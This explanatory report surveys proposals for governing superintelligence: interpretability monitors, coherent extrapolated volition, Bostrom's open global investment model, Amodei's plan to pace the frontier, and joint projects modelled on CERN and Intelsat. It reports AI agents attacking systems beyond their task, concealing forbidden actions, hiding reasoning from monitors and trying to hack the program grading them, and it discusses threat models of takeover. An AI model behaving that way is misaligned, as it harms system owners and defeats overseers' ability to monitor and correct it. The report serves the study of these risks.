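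Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might one day make such judgements less necessary by showing directly what a system is trying to do. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand fully how models work, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising than a full account of its mechanisms, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

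The need for these tools is growing because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. AI agents have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, so investigators increasingly need to know what a model was thinking.

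A different institution would not make neural networks easier to understand, but it could change how long people wait for tools to understand them. A regulator or a joint project could hold back any model whose reasoning its monitors could not follow, while a company that did so alone would lose ground to its rivals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), so two leading company teams have now turned to more immediate problems. A public laboratory with a ten-year budget could pay for the slower work of full reverse-engineering, though it might not succeed.

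### Leaving the choice of values to the system

If alignment research succeeds and developers can give a superintelligence any goal they like, they still need an alignment target. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the system itself works out what humanity would want.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to extend this reasoning to everyone alive. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

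Yudkowsky's procedure would weigh how strong and settled preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and settled one held by 10%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the system would stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely. He meant the procedure as a starting point that could replace itself with whatever arrangement humanity turned out to want.

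Rivals would have less to fight over if every project intended to install the same procedure and that procedure counted everyone, because losing the race would be more tolerable. In the race model, enmity between the teams (e) would fall and the leader could take more precautions. Yudkowsky says that if terrorists were programming a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, he would advise them to include all of humanity. He thinks they would give him the same advice.

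Nobody knows how to build coherent extrapolated volition. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems, that it is difficult to implement and that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. A working version would also depend on many contestable choices, such as how far to extrapolate and how much agreement to require. Yudkowsky would count the people alive today and let their extrapolated wishes determine whether chimpanzees should have a say. He admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision" and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different futures.

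The result might also be unjust. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of humanity, even after extrapolation, might vote to exclude the other 20%. He declines to rule this out with a bill of rights, because programmers who wrote one would be imposing their own morality on the world. He suggests a possible safeguard, a "Last Judge", who would be a tolerant and broad-minded person shown the predicted outcome and allowed to answer only yes or no. After a no, the programmers could try another procedure, but he would allow them about three attempts in all, so that they could not keep trying until they got a future they liked.

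Someone would have to appoint that judge, enforce the limit on attempts, and check that the programmers had installed the procedure they promised rather than one that extrapolated their employer's wishes. All of this would have to happen before the system started, while the company or government that owned the computers could still change the instructions.

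## The case for existing companies and democratic governments

Courts, company boards and elected legislatures already check what programmers and their employers do, though not always well. Some writers would rather improve these institutions than rely on a new global body, which might come too late or work less well. Bostrom suggests that companies build AGI under a government's rules and sell shares to people and states worldwide. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China and to coordinate among themselves without waiting for an agreement with Beijing.

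### Open global investment

Bostrom's open global investment model has five elements. Companies building AGI would welcome shareholders from every country, and legal and practical barriers would make it hard for any government to seize the companies. The companies would adopt stronger internal governance than most large firms have, such as boards that meet more often and have their own means of oversight. A government would set the rules for responsible development, perhaps in partnership with the companies. States would add international agreements to the extent that these proved desirable and feasible.

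Much of the model exists already, so its supporters would mainly resist nationalisation and try to spread share ownership. When Bostrom was writing in June 2025, ordinary investors could own part of OpenAI or Anthropic only indirectly, through listed companies that had invested in them. Anthropic has since gone public (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Bostrom intends the model for the years before full superintelligence. He offers it for comparison with other proposals and does not claim to be very confident in it.

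Bostrom argues that it would be more inclusive than an American government project, and measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction p of humanity shares something equally and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. An American project would therefore have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal say. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal, and taxes on the profits would spread the gains further.

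His model does less well on the same formula when the alternative is a coalition. The eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar considered most likely to join one have about 9% of the world's people, so a project owned equally by their citizens would have a coefficient of 0.91. On this measure, open investment is no more inclusive than such a project, and much less inclusive than a United Nations project in which everyone had an equal share.

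The figure for share ownership also measures financial stakes rather than votes. In Bostrom's example, anyone may buy class A shares, which carry one vote each, while class B shares carry ten votes and class C shares a thousand. The company might sell the more powerful classes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, or keep class C for its founders. If the founders own 2% of the company, all in class C, and everyone else holds class A, the founders have 95% of the votes. A foreign government that has bought 20% of the company, the upper limit Bostrom suggests for any one country, has less than 1%. He gives the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be spread widely, but he notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta.

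Even a foreign shareholder with many votes could not overrule the host government (the United States, in Bostrom's main example). That government could set safety standards, block a product or forbid its export. Foreign investors would keep their shares but might have no access to what the company had built. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, describes a mild example from June 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's.

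Foreign governments would have some ways to influence the company that private investors lack. They could regulate its products at home, put diplomatic pressure on Washington, and sue in American courts if the company neglected any legal duty to benefit the public. As a last resort, they could seize any data centres on their territory. Bostrom also describes a technical safeguard in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. If nine countries took part and four messages were required, six countries would have to withhold theirs to halt the work.

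### Why Bostrom prefers companies to a new project

A publicly run project would take power from the people who now lead, staff and finance AI companies, so they would probably fight it. Open investment gives them a reason to cooperate. It also gives politicians and wealthy families in many countries a personal interest in protecting the company from seizure. Defence contractors have long protected themselves by spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs, so Bostrom thinks it would need influential allies even more than those contractors do.

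Rival states would get a share of the profits too, and might race a little less hard. The race model gives a rough idea of the effect. A country that would otherwise get nothing from a rival's success has an enmity, e, of 1. If it owned 20% of the rival's company and cared only about the money, e would fall to 0.8. With the leader ahead by 0.2, the chance of safety would rise from 20% to 25%. That improvement is worth having, but it would not end a race. Bostrom claims only that foreign shareholding might reduce the urgency of rival projects "at the margins".

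His case on speed is more convincing. A company can start with existing corporate law and private money, while a joint project needs a treaty, a budget and a new organisation. Even with good regulators, he expects some decisions in an intelligence explosion to come too fast for rule-making, much as a general cannot run a battle by issuing regulations. A lot would then depend on the judgement of whoever held the key positions. He suggests that officials meet regularly with the company or work inside it, so they can follow events without running the project.

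Bostrom compares open investment with three public alternatives. A new Manhattan Project would exclude other countries and put development inside the secretive part of the state, where coups are harder to detect. A project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be fairer between countries, but its staff would come from all over the world and might steal dangerous models before anyone had made them safe. It also wouldn't stop companies and governments from running competing projects unless they agreed to give those up. Like open investment, an Intelsat-style consortium would give members votes roughly in line with their contributions, but it would leave out the private investors Bostrom relies on to resist a seizure.

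He also doubts that treaties would bind the United States. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Those agreements were not formal treaties, but Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later law. Private property has stronger protection because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes it, and foreigners can claim these rights in American courts.

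Compensation, however, protects the value of a stake but not control over the asset. In one of Bostrom's examples, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in 1868 and seized them within a decade, after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. A foreign government that had lost its say over a superintelligence might also refuse money, and it would probably not have a century to wait for a court ruling.

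### Objections to open investment

People in poor countries could buy few shares or none. Bostrom admits this is unfair but argues that the realistic alternatives, a private company or an American state project, would give them even less. Governments, charities and religious bodies could buy shares for them and let them vote on how to use the influence. This is a fair answer for countries with large investment funds, but a heavily indebted country would have to borrow to buy very little influence.

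When Bostrom posted the paper to a forum, one reader objected that it would reward the people who had increased the danger. This reader had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, at a valuation of $1 billion, to avoid contributing to the risk of human extinction. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Bostrom replied that society should be slow to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily, for instance with an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars. Such a tax would reduce the founders' wealth but not their voting power.

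Another reader pointed out that the people running a company can use it for purposes that other shareholders never approved, such as designing a superintelligence to favour themselves. Bostrom answered that officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He added that under open investment a dangerous step needs the consent of both the company and the government, whereas in a state project it needs only the government's.

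As with the leaders of a coalition, the second veto adds much less protection if both sides share a motive, such as staying ahead of China. It would also do little to stop a president and a chief executive who were plotting together.

A reader questioned Bostrom's suggestion that the model could work in any country, because Chinese courts give investors much weaker protection. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. The distinction is sound, but it weakens his case, since feasibility is one of his main arguments. American protection has limits too. By his own account, the Supreme Court let the government cancel promises to pay debts in gold during the Depression, and emergency laws let presidents freeze foreign assets in a crisis. The arrival of superintelligence would probably count as such a crisis.

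Some readers thought the paper missed the main danger, an AI that tries to take over by itself. Bostrom conceded that it does not specifically deal with this, and said the same was true of the other models. One critic rejected the whole project and would not risk humanity even at odds of 99 to 1. Bostrom answered that a person alive today could expect a much longer life with AGI, even if the chance of aligning it were quite small. For example, someone with 40 years left who would die in five if alignment failed, but live another thousand after that if it worked, would break even at a 3.5% chance of success. This calculation counts only the person's own years, so it leaves out future generations. It also does not address the critic's further complaint that nobody asked the other people at risk.

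### One Western project or several

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or many. Competition should bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is much like earlier technologies. But if a misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic, the leading company needs to be able to stop at a critical point and test its safeguards, which is hard with competitors close behind. A government that wanted a single project could license only one company or force the others to merge with it, without nationalising any of them.

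In its analysis, Forethought came down weakly against a single Western project, because the gain in caution was uncertain and the added danger of a seizure of power seemed larger. The size of the gain depends on China. In the race model with e = 1, suppose two American companies have capabilities of 1 and 0.95 and the best Chinese developer has 0.8. The leader's advantage is 0.05, so the chance of safety is 5%. If the American companies merge, their advantage over China is 0.2 and the chance rises to 20%. But if the merger alarms Beijing and its response raises the Chinese developer to 0.9, the chance is 10%.

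The merger must also not raise the risk of a seizure of power too much. Suppose it cuts the risk of losing control from 20% to 15%, and that the risk of a seizure, if humans keep control, is 5% with several companies. The chance of avoiding both dangers is then 76% without the merger. The merger improves that chance only if it keeps the risk of a seizure below about 11%. Nobody can estimate these risks well enough to say whether a real merger would do so.

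Security does not clearly favour either a single project or several competing companies. A single project has fewer buildings to guard and fewer employees to vet, but it puts every advance in one place, which gives foreign spies an obvious target. Timing is a modest reason not to merge now. A government can merge companies later if it sees an intelligence explosion coming, but it would struggle to restore real competition after their staff, chips and model weights had been combined for years. A late merger would be rushed, though, and the leading company might by then be strong enough to resist it.

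The main benefit of a merger is that the leader can pause without falling behind. Separate companies could get some of that benefit by agreeing on how fast to develop AI, which is roughly what Amodei proposes.

### The argument for a democratic lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for an American lead that would leave time for safety work. Bostrom cites that essay for the idea of an American "Manhattan project for AI" competing with a Chinese one. Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit*, published after the February 2025 summit, similarly called for democracies to stay ahead so that authoritarian states could not use AI to dominate the world militarily, and for controls on the supply of chips.

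A democratic state could still do great harm with a superintelligence, but voters, independent courts and journalists would have some chance of restraining the government. An authoritarian government has already removed most of those restraints. This is a good reason to prefer that a democracy lead if somebody has to. The argument is weaker if a superintelligence would let the government abolish the restraints, and it doesn't apply if nobody can control the system.

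In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complained that legislation moves far too slowly for AI. Congress can take several years to act, and he thought AI might need only another year or two to match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Safety advocates had asked for transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs because little else seemed possible, but he now said these measures were not enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* observed that the cooperation he had in mind was mainly an alliance of democracies, separated from autocracies by supply chains and export controls.

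### Amodei's three steps

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down. He says proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive, scheme or act on their own well enough to be worth studying. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models show many of the failures researchers need to understand, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger.

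Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident named after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed individual members for the good of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

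His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', so they can inspect both training and finished models and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, paying proper attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

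The steps are ordered by whose consent they need. Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own. The evaluators' reports would then let companies check one another's promises, and an agreement to slow down would be worth little without those checks. Companies that share a legal system can also ask a government to enforce an agreement, but the United States and China cannot. Amodei does not insist on a strict sequence, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others. Even the second step, an agreement between companies, has legal problems because the law often forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back, and he says it will need government support.

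According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had backed the plan by the evening of the day it appeared, while two days earlier Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against slowing down. Others asked why a company should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. In a summary of that article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to their supervisors under threat of serious government penalties.

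By the end of November, Amodei was also asking for penalties of a kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting the federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. If Congress passes such a law, this would answer part of Karpf's objection, because Congress and the courts would hold companies to their word.

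Amodei still thinks a company can improve other companies by example. He asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those firms then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but considers Anthropic's own standard far too low for superintelligence. If he is right, even the company with the best safety practices could build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

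### How much time a lead can buy

In his first essay, Amodei also says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slowed further, he thinks the Chinese projects would go ahead, run the same alignment risks with less care and perhaps gain military dominance.

If China keeps its pace, the time American developers gain by slowing down until it catches up equals their lead. With a lead of seven months, Epoch AI's average for 2023 to late 2025, developers who slowed to half speed would lose half a month of their lead every month and all of it after 14 months. They would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, leaving seven extra months for safety work. A smaller slowdown would take longer to use up the lead but gain the same seven months. The table gives the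 extra time from going at half speed until China draws level, if both sides would otherwise advance equally fast.

| American lead at the start | Extra time if China keeps its pace | Extra time if China slows to three-quarters of its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |

By all the recent estimates, the lead is too short to allow the year or two that Amodei wants unless China slows as well. China might slow because of an agreement, because export controls deprive it of chips, or because its developers learn less from American models when those models improve more slowly. This explains why he wants the United States to hold firm on export controls while it seeks an agreement with Beijing. It also means his second step depends more on the third than their order suggests.

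Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

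Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If alignment needs one extra year, democracies may be able to get most of that time from their own lead. If it needs ten, their lead is too small to matter much, and the order of the steps should probably be reversed.

### Whether a race for the lead provokes the rival

An American lead in AI may reassure the US government but frighten China's. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. A country can be ahead in language models and behind in robots, factories or energy, and a better benchmark score does not mean it can build more drones. Bauschard also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but, when discussing China,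 assumes AI will obey whichever government owns it.

His main worry, which Rendall and colleagues share, is that Chinese leaders might think an overwhelming American lead left them little time to act. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

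The logic can be made explicit. Suppose a state is sure that waiting will leave it permanently behind. It values its present position at 1 and the inferior one at d, which lies between 0 and 1. A strike costs c and has a probability p of preserving its position. Striking is better than waiting if

p(1 − d) > c.

With p at 50%, a state that expects to lose everything (d = 0) would strike if the cost of striking were below 0.5. If it believed a guarantee that raised d to 0.6, it would strike only if the cost were below 0.2. How the leader would treat the loser therefore matters as well as the size of the lead. Bostrom's foreign shares could help if the rival trusted American courts.

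Defenders of a democratic lead can point to the other terms. A larger lead may make a strike less likely to succeed, and retaliation raises c, the cost of striking, which nuclear weapons already make enormous. But the lead is dangerous while it is growing, because the rival then has most to lose by waiting and may still be able to stop it. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, keeping a hostile and capable rival slightly behind is similarly risky.

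The language used to argue for a lead may also do harm. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to The Straits Times by a freelance policy adviser, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after labelling it a "grave danger". The letter mentions a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. It acknowledges that the study was not about leaders, and governments have often negotiated with states they denounced. Still, a president who has told voters that China cannot be trusted with AI will find it harder to win their support for a treaty that requires trusting China. Amodei's November essay does welcome a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, so the framing has not prevented every form of cooperation.

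### Reforming institutions and building resilience

Bostrom and Amodei both concentrate on the companies that build the most capable systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) start with how society adopts AI. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast the effects arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative without resembling a separate species.

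The November essay sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's potential and the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously. According to Kapoor and colleagues, so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who treat superintelligence as all-powerful and look mainly to slowing it down. People who see only the obstacles tend to defend existing professions and rules as they are. The missing position is to take both seriously and seek to reform institutions.

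Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster but clinical trials will still take years. They would ask which parts of testing a regulator could safely speed up, perhaps with computer simulations, whereas an enthusiast ignores the trials and a sceptic looks no further than the delay. They take the same approach to AI's dangers, proposing a broad set of defences of which alignment is only one. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to be able to withstand misuse and accidents, and they call this resilience the most neglected defence.

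Resilience has an advantage over every plan for a single project because it does not depend on who builds the dangerous system or whether rivals have signed an agreement. If other safeguards fail 10% of the time and society can withstand half of those failures, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5%. Well-defended computers would limit the damage from the attack on the internet that Amodei fears. Independent courts and a divided army would make a seizure of power harder. But a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage could overcome such defences almost by definition, so resilience is most effective if no system ever gets that far ahead.

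Whether an intelligence explosion will happen depends largely on how far AI can automate AI research. Amodei says this automation has begun. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but they find that AI is improving rapidly on tasks with checkable answers and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is growing. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The alignment research described earlier fits this pattern, with AI ahead of people on measurable failures and behind them in judging proposals. The gap could close, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve. An intelligence explosion might also begin before AI can write good papers, because much of AI research consists of running experiments whose results a computer can score.

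Institutional reform is also slow. A hospital may take years to replace its computers, and a legislature may take longer to rewrite its emergency powers, while Amodei was worried about attacks six to 12 months away. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, and building resilience may require that time as much as alignment does.

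## Proposals to build superintelligence jointly

Putting competitors into the same project is one way to get more time for alignment and resilience, because it gives them less reason to race. Proposals range from a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly to a loose network of public research centres. They differ in who joins, who votes, who builds the system, what outsiders must stop doing, who benefits and who can shut the project down.

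### CERN and Intelsat

Most of the designs borrow from one of two organisations. One is CERN, near Geneva, which lets countries share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. Governments took just under three years to set it up, from a first resolution at a UNESCO meeting in December 1951 to the founding convention's entry into force in September 1954. Each member state has one vote on the governing council, and richer members pay more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that CERN had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, so it has worked across a geopolitical divide.

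CERN is a weak model for the security of a joint AI project. It publishes its results, which have little direct military value. A superintelligence's weights would also be much easier to steal than a 27-kilometre accelerator, because they could fit on a few storage drives. A joint AI project might also have to stop others from building superintelligence, whereas CERN never had to stop anyone else from building an accelerator.

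Intelsat built a satellite network of commercial and strategic value. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Congress committed the United States to a global satellite system in August 1962, before any talks with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements two years later. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired others to build it.

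Intelsat based each country's votes on its use of the system, which was at first estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

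The United States got these terms quickly because it promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements took from 1969 to 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so trading later influence for early control made sense. A lead in AGI might grow instead, and the United States would then have little reason to give up votes in a renegotiation.

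Allies also have more bargaining power now. In 1964 the Europeans could not build a rival satellite system, but American AI now depends on Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. This could get them better terms but slow the talks. AGI has greater military value than communications satellites, so governments may be less willing to share it. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce a joint project's rules against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage, an advantage that a satellite network could never have given.

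### One laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one laboratory in the world be allowed to train the most advanced AI. Any country could join the consortium, perhaps with the United States and China leading. Members would require cloud providers to refuse training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and would withhold advanced chips from countries that did not comply. Smaller systems for tasks such as medical imaging could continue as before.

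The consortium's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and look for designs whose workings people can understand. They would move on to more capable systems only after proving the current ones safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work on computers cut off from the internet and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. The early benefits would be scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with another country.

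This design reduces the risk of losing control more than most do, because it removes both the race and the pressure to sell. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge two technical weaknesses. First, a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model might be safe inside the laboratory, but if it leaked, others could use it to make the largest models far more capable. Second, a fixed compute cap limits capability less as algorithms improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run just under the cap in four years would match a run 81 times larger today. The consortium would have to keep lowering the cap, which would bring more ordinary developers under the ban.

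Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how members would vote, and they set aside the question of whether governments would accept the ban. The missing voting rule is a serious gap, because a laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI would be very dangerous if one member took control of it.

Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, adds an emergency system in which officials would watch for danger, raise an alarm and order developers or data centres to stop. They would hold drills, such as having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. These drills would make it easier to stop a company, but Miotti says much less about who could stop the consortium. He also imagined most major AI powers signing a treaty within a year of the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but three years later no such treaty exists.

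### Joint research without a monopoly

Less ambitious proposals would let companies keep developing AI. Ho and colleagues described two of these in 2023. One, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or funds advanced systems for countries unable to build their own, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi pools money to buy vaccines for poor countries. It could offer access as a reward to governments that regulate AI strictly or limit its military use. But a system powerful enough to be an attractive reward would probably also be useful for attacks. Excluding governments that might misuse it would reduce that risk, but the Collaborative would then lose influence over the governments whose restraint matters most.

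The proposed AI Safety Project would do only safety research, with enough chips and engineers to work at large scale, and would publish its safety findings. It would need the companies' models, which they might refuse to share for fear of copying. Many tests need only the access a paying customer has. Interpretability research needs the weights, although older and less sensitive models may be good enough for some of it. This design requires the least from everyone and could probably start soonest. It would help against loss of control if companies used its findings, but would do little to slow a race or prevent a seizure of power.

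People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for both kinds of project and for several others. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls arguing for one in 2017 with medicine in mind, because some problems may be too complex for one laboratory and not profitable enough for companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It also cites a July 2024 news report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had referred approvingly to a €100 billion "CERN for AI". Sastry and colleagues distinguish a shared computing centre for any large AI project from projects that would build frontier models, serve public goods such as clean energy, or study safety.

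Sastry and colleagues argue that rivals could build trust by raising their contributions in turn. Suppose a country can afford to spend 100 on advanced AI. If it puts 40 into the joint project, it could be hiding a competing project worth 60. If it puts in 70, it can hide no more than 30, and the joint project also has everyone else's money. A larger contribution is therefore stronger evidence of good faith. This works only if the others know roughly what the country can afford, which is harder to judge when a government can commandeer private data centres.

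A member with serious safety concerns could ask the project to halt before its next phase. Access to the finished model could come through a controlled online service, or through licensed bodies in each country that held the weights and guarded them extremely well. Sastry and colleagues warn that a full version of the project would be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that there is no widely accepted plan for governing it.

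Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposes an international network of laboratories in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). They would develop safe AI and defences against "rogue" systems with harmful goals. He prefers several laboratories to one because he wants to avoid both a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of power. *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* specifies that they should be non-profit and independent of governments, under strong governance with an international democratic mandate. In comments to an American advisory committee, Bengio describes the network as decentralised but coordinated. He adds that poorer countries should share in the benefits, to give them a reason to sign a treaty that would also subject them to monitoring.

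Using several laboratories makes it harder to seize power but increases the risk that a model is stolen. If five laboratories held the same model and each had an independent 5% chance of losing it to thieves, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. But a government that seized one laboratory would still face four others with the same abilities. Bengio's network therefore suits someone who worries more about a seizure of power than about the spread of dangerous models.

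### A compute organisation that its members can switch off

A 2026 plan combines a central organisation with many independent ways to stop it. The organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few closely watched sites, starting with existing data centres. It would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which in 1952 placed the coal and steel industries of six countries, some of them recent wartime enemies, under a common authority. A strong executive would make quick decisions, while a council of governments could check it and a parliament could dismiss it. As conditions stabilised, countries would regain some control of the chips under quotas that took account of population and need.

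Members could impose a pause against the executive's wishes. Perhaps 30% of them, acting together, could switch off a data centre remotely, so a corrupt majority could not protect a dangerous project. As a last resort, any state with the means could destroy the data centre with missiles. The planners would put the sites far from cities to limit casualties.

These powers would make it harder to seize control, but they would also raise the risk of war, since a false alarm could lead one nuclear-armed state to attack another's most valuable property. Under the plan, European states would also announce in advance which AI developments they would act against, to push reluctant governments into joining. If the United States or China ignored the warning, the Europeans would have to attack or lose their credibility. Remote switches with a low voting threshold are the more promising part of the plan,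 and they do not depend on the missiles.

### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, Forethought published William MacAskill's more detailed plan for a joint project. The table compares it with the other designs that involve building or distributing frontier AI.

| | AGI consortium | Frontier AI Collaborative | CERN for frontier AI | Compute organisation | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
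| Who joins | Any country | Governments and companies | Several countries, ideally including rivals | Any country | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies |
| Who votes | Left open | Left open | Left open | Governments, with a strong executive | Countries, in proportion to equity |
| Who builds | Its own researchers | Companies, under contract | A publicly funded project | The organisation | Companies, under contract |
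| What outsiders must stop | Training above a compute cap | Nothing | Nothing | Research above a compute threshold | Training above a compute threshold without approval |
| Who benefits | All members equally | Countries with poor access to AI | Participating countries | Members, by need and population | Investors, and countries that keep the rules |
| Who can shut it down | World leaders, in an emergency | Left open | Members could seek a temporary halt | A minority of members | The founders |

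MacAskill chose the five English-speaking founders because they already share intelligence with each other, and the other four because the chip industry depends on them. The eight smaller founders would agree on their demands before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did with Intelsat. Other governments could then buy equity, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

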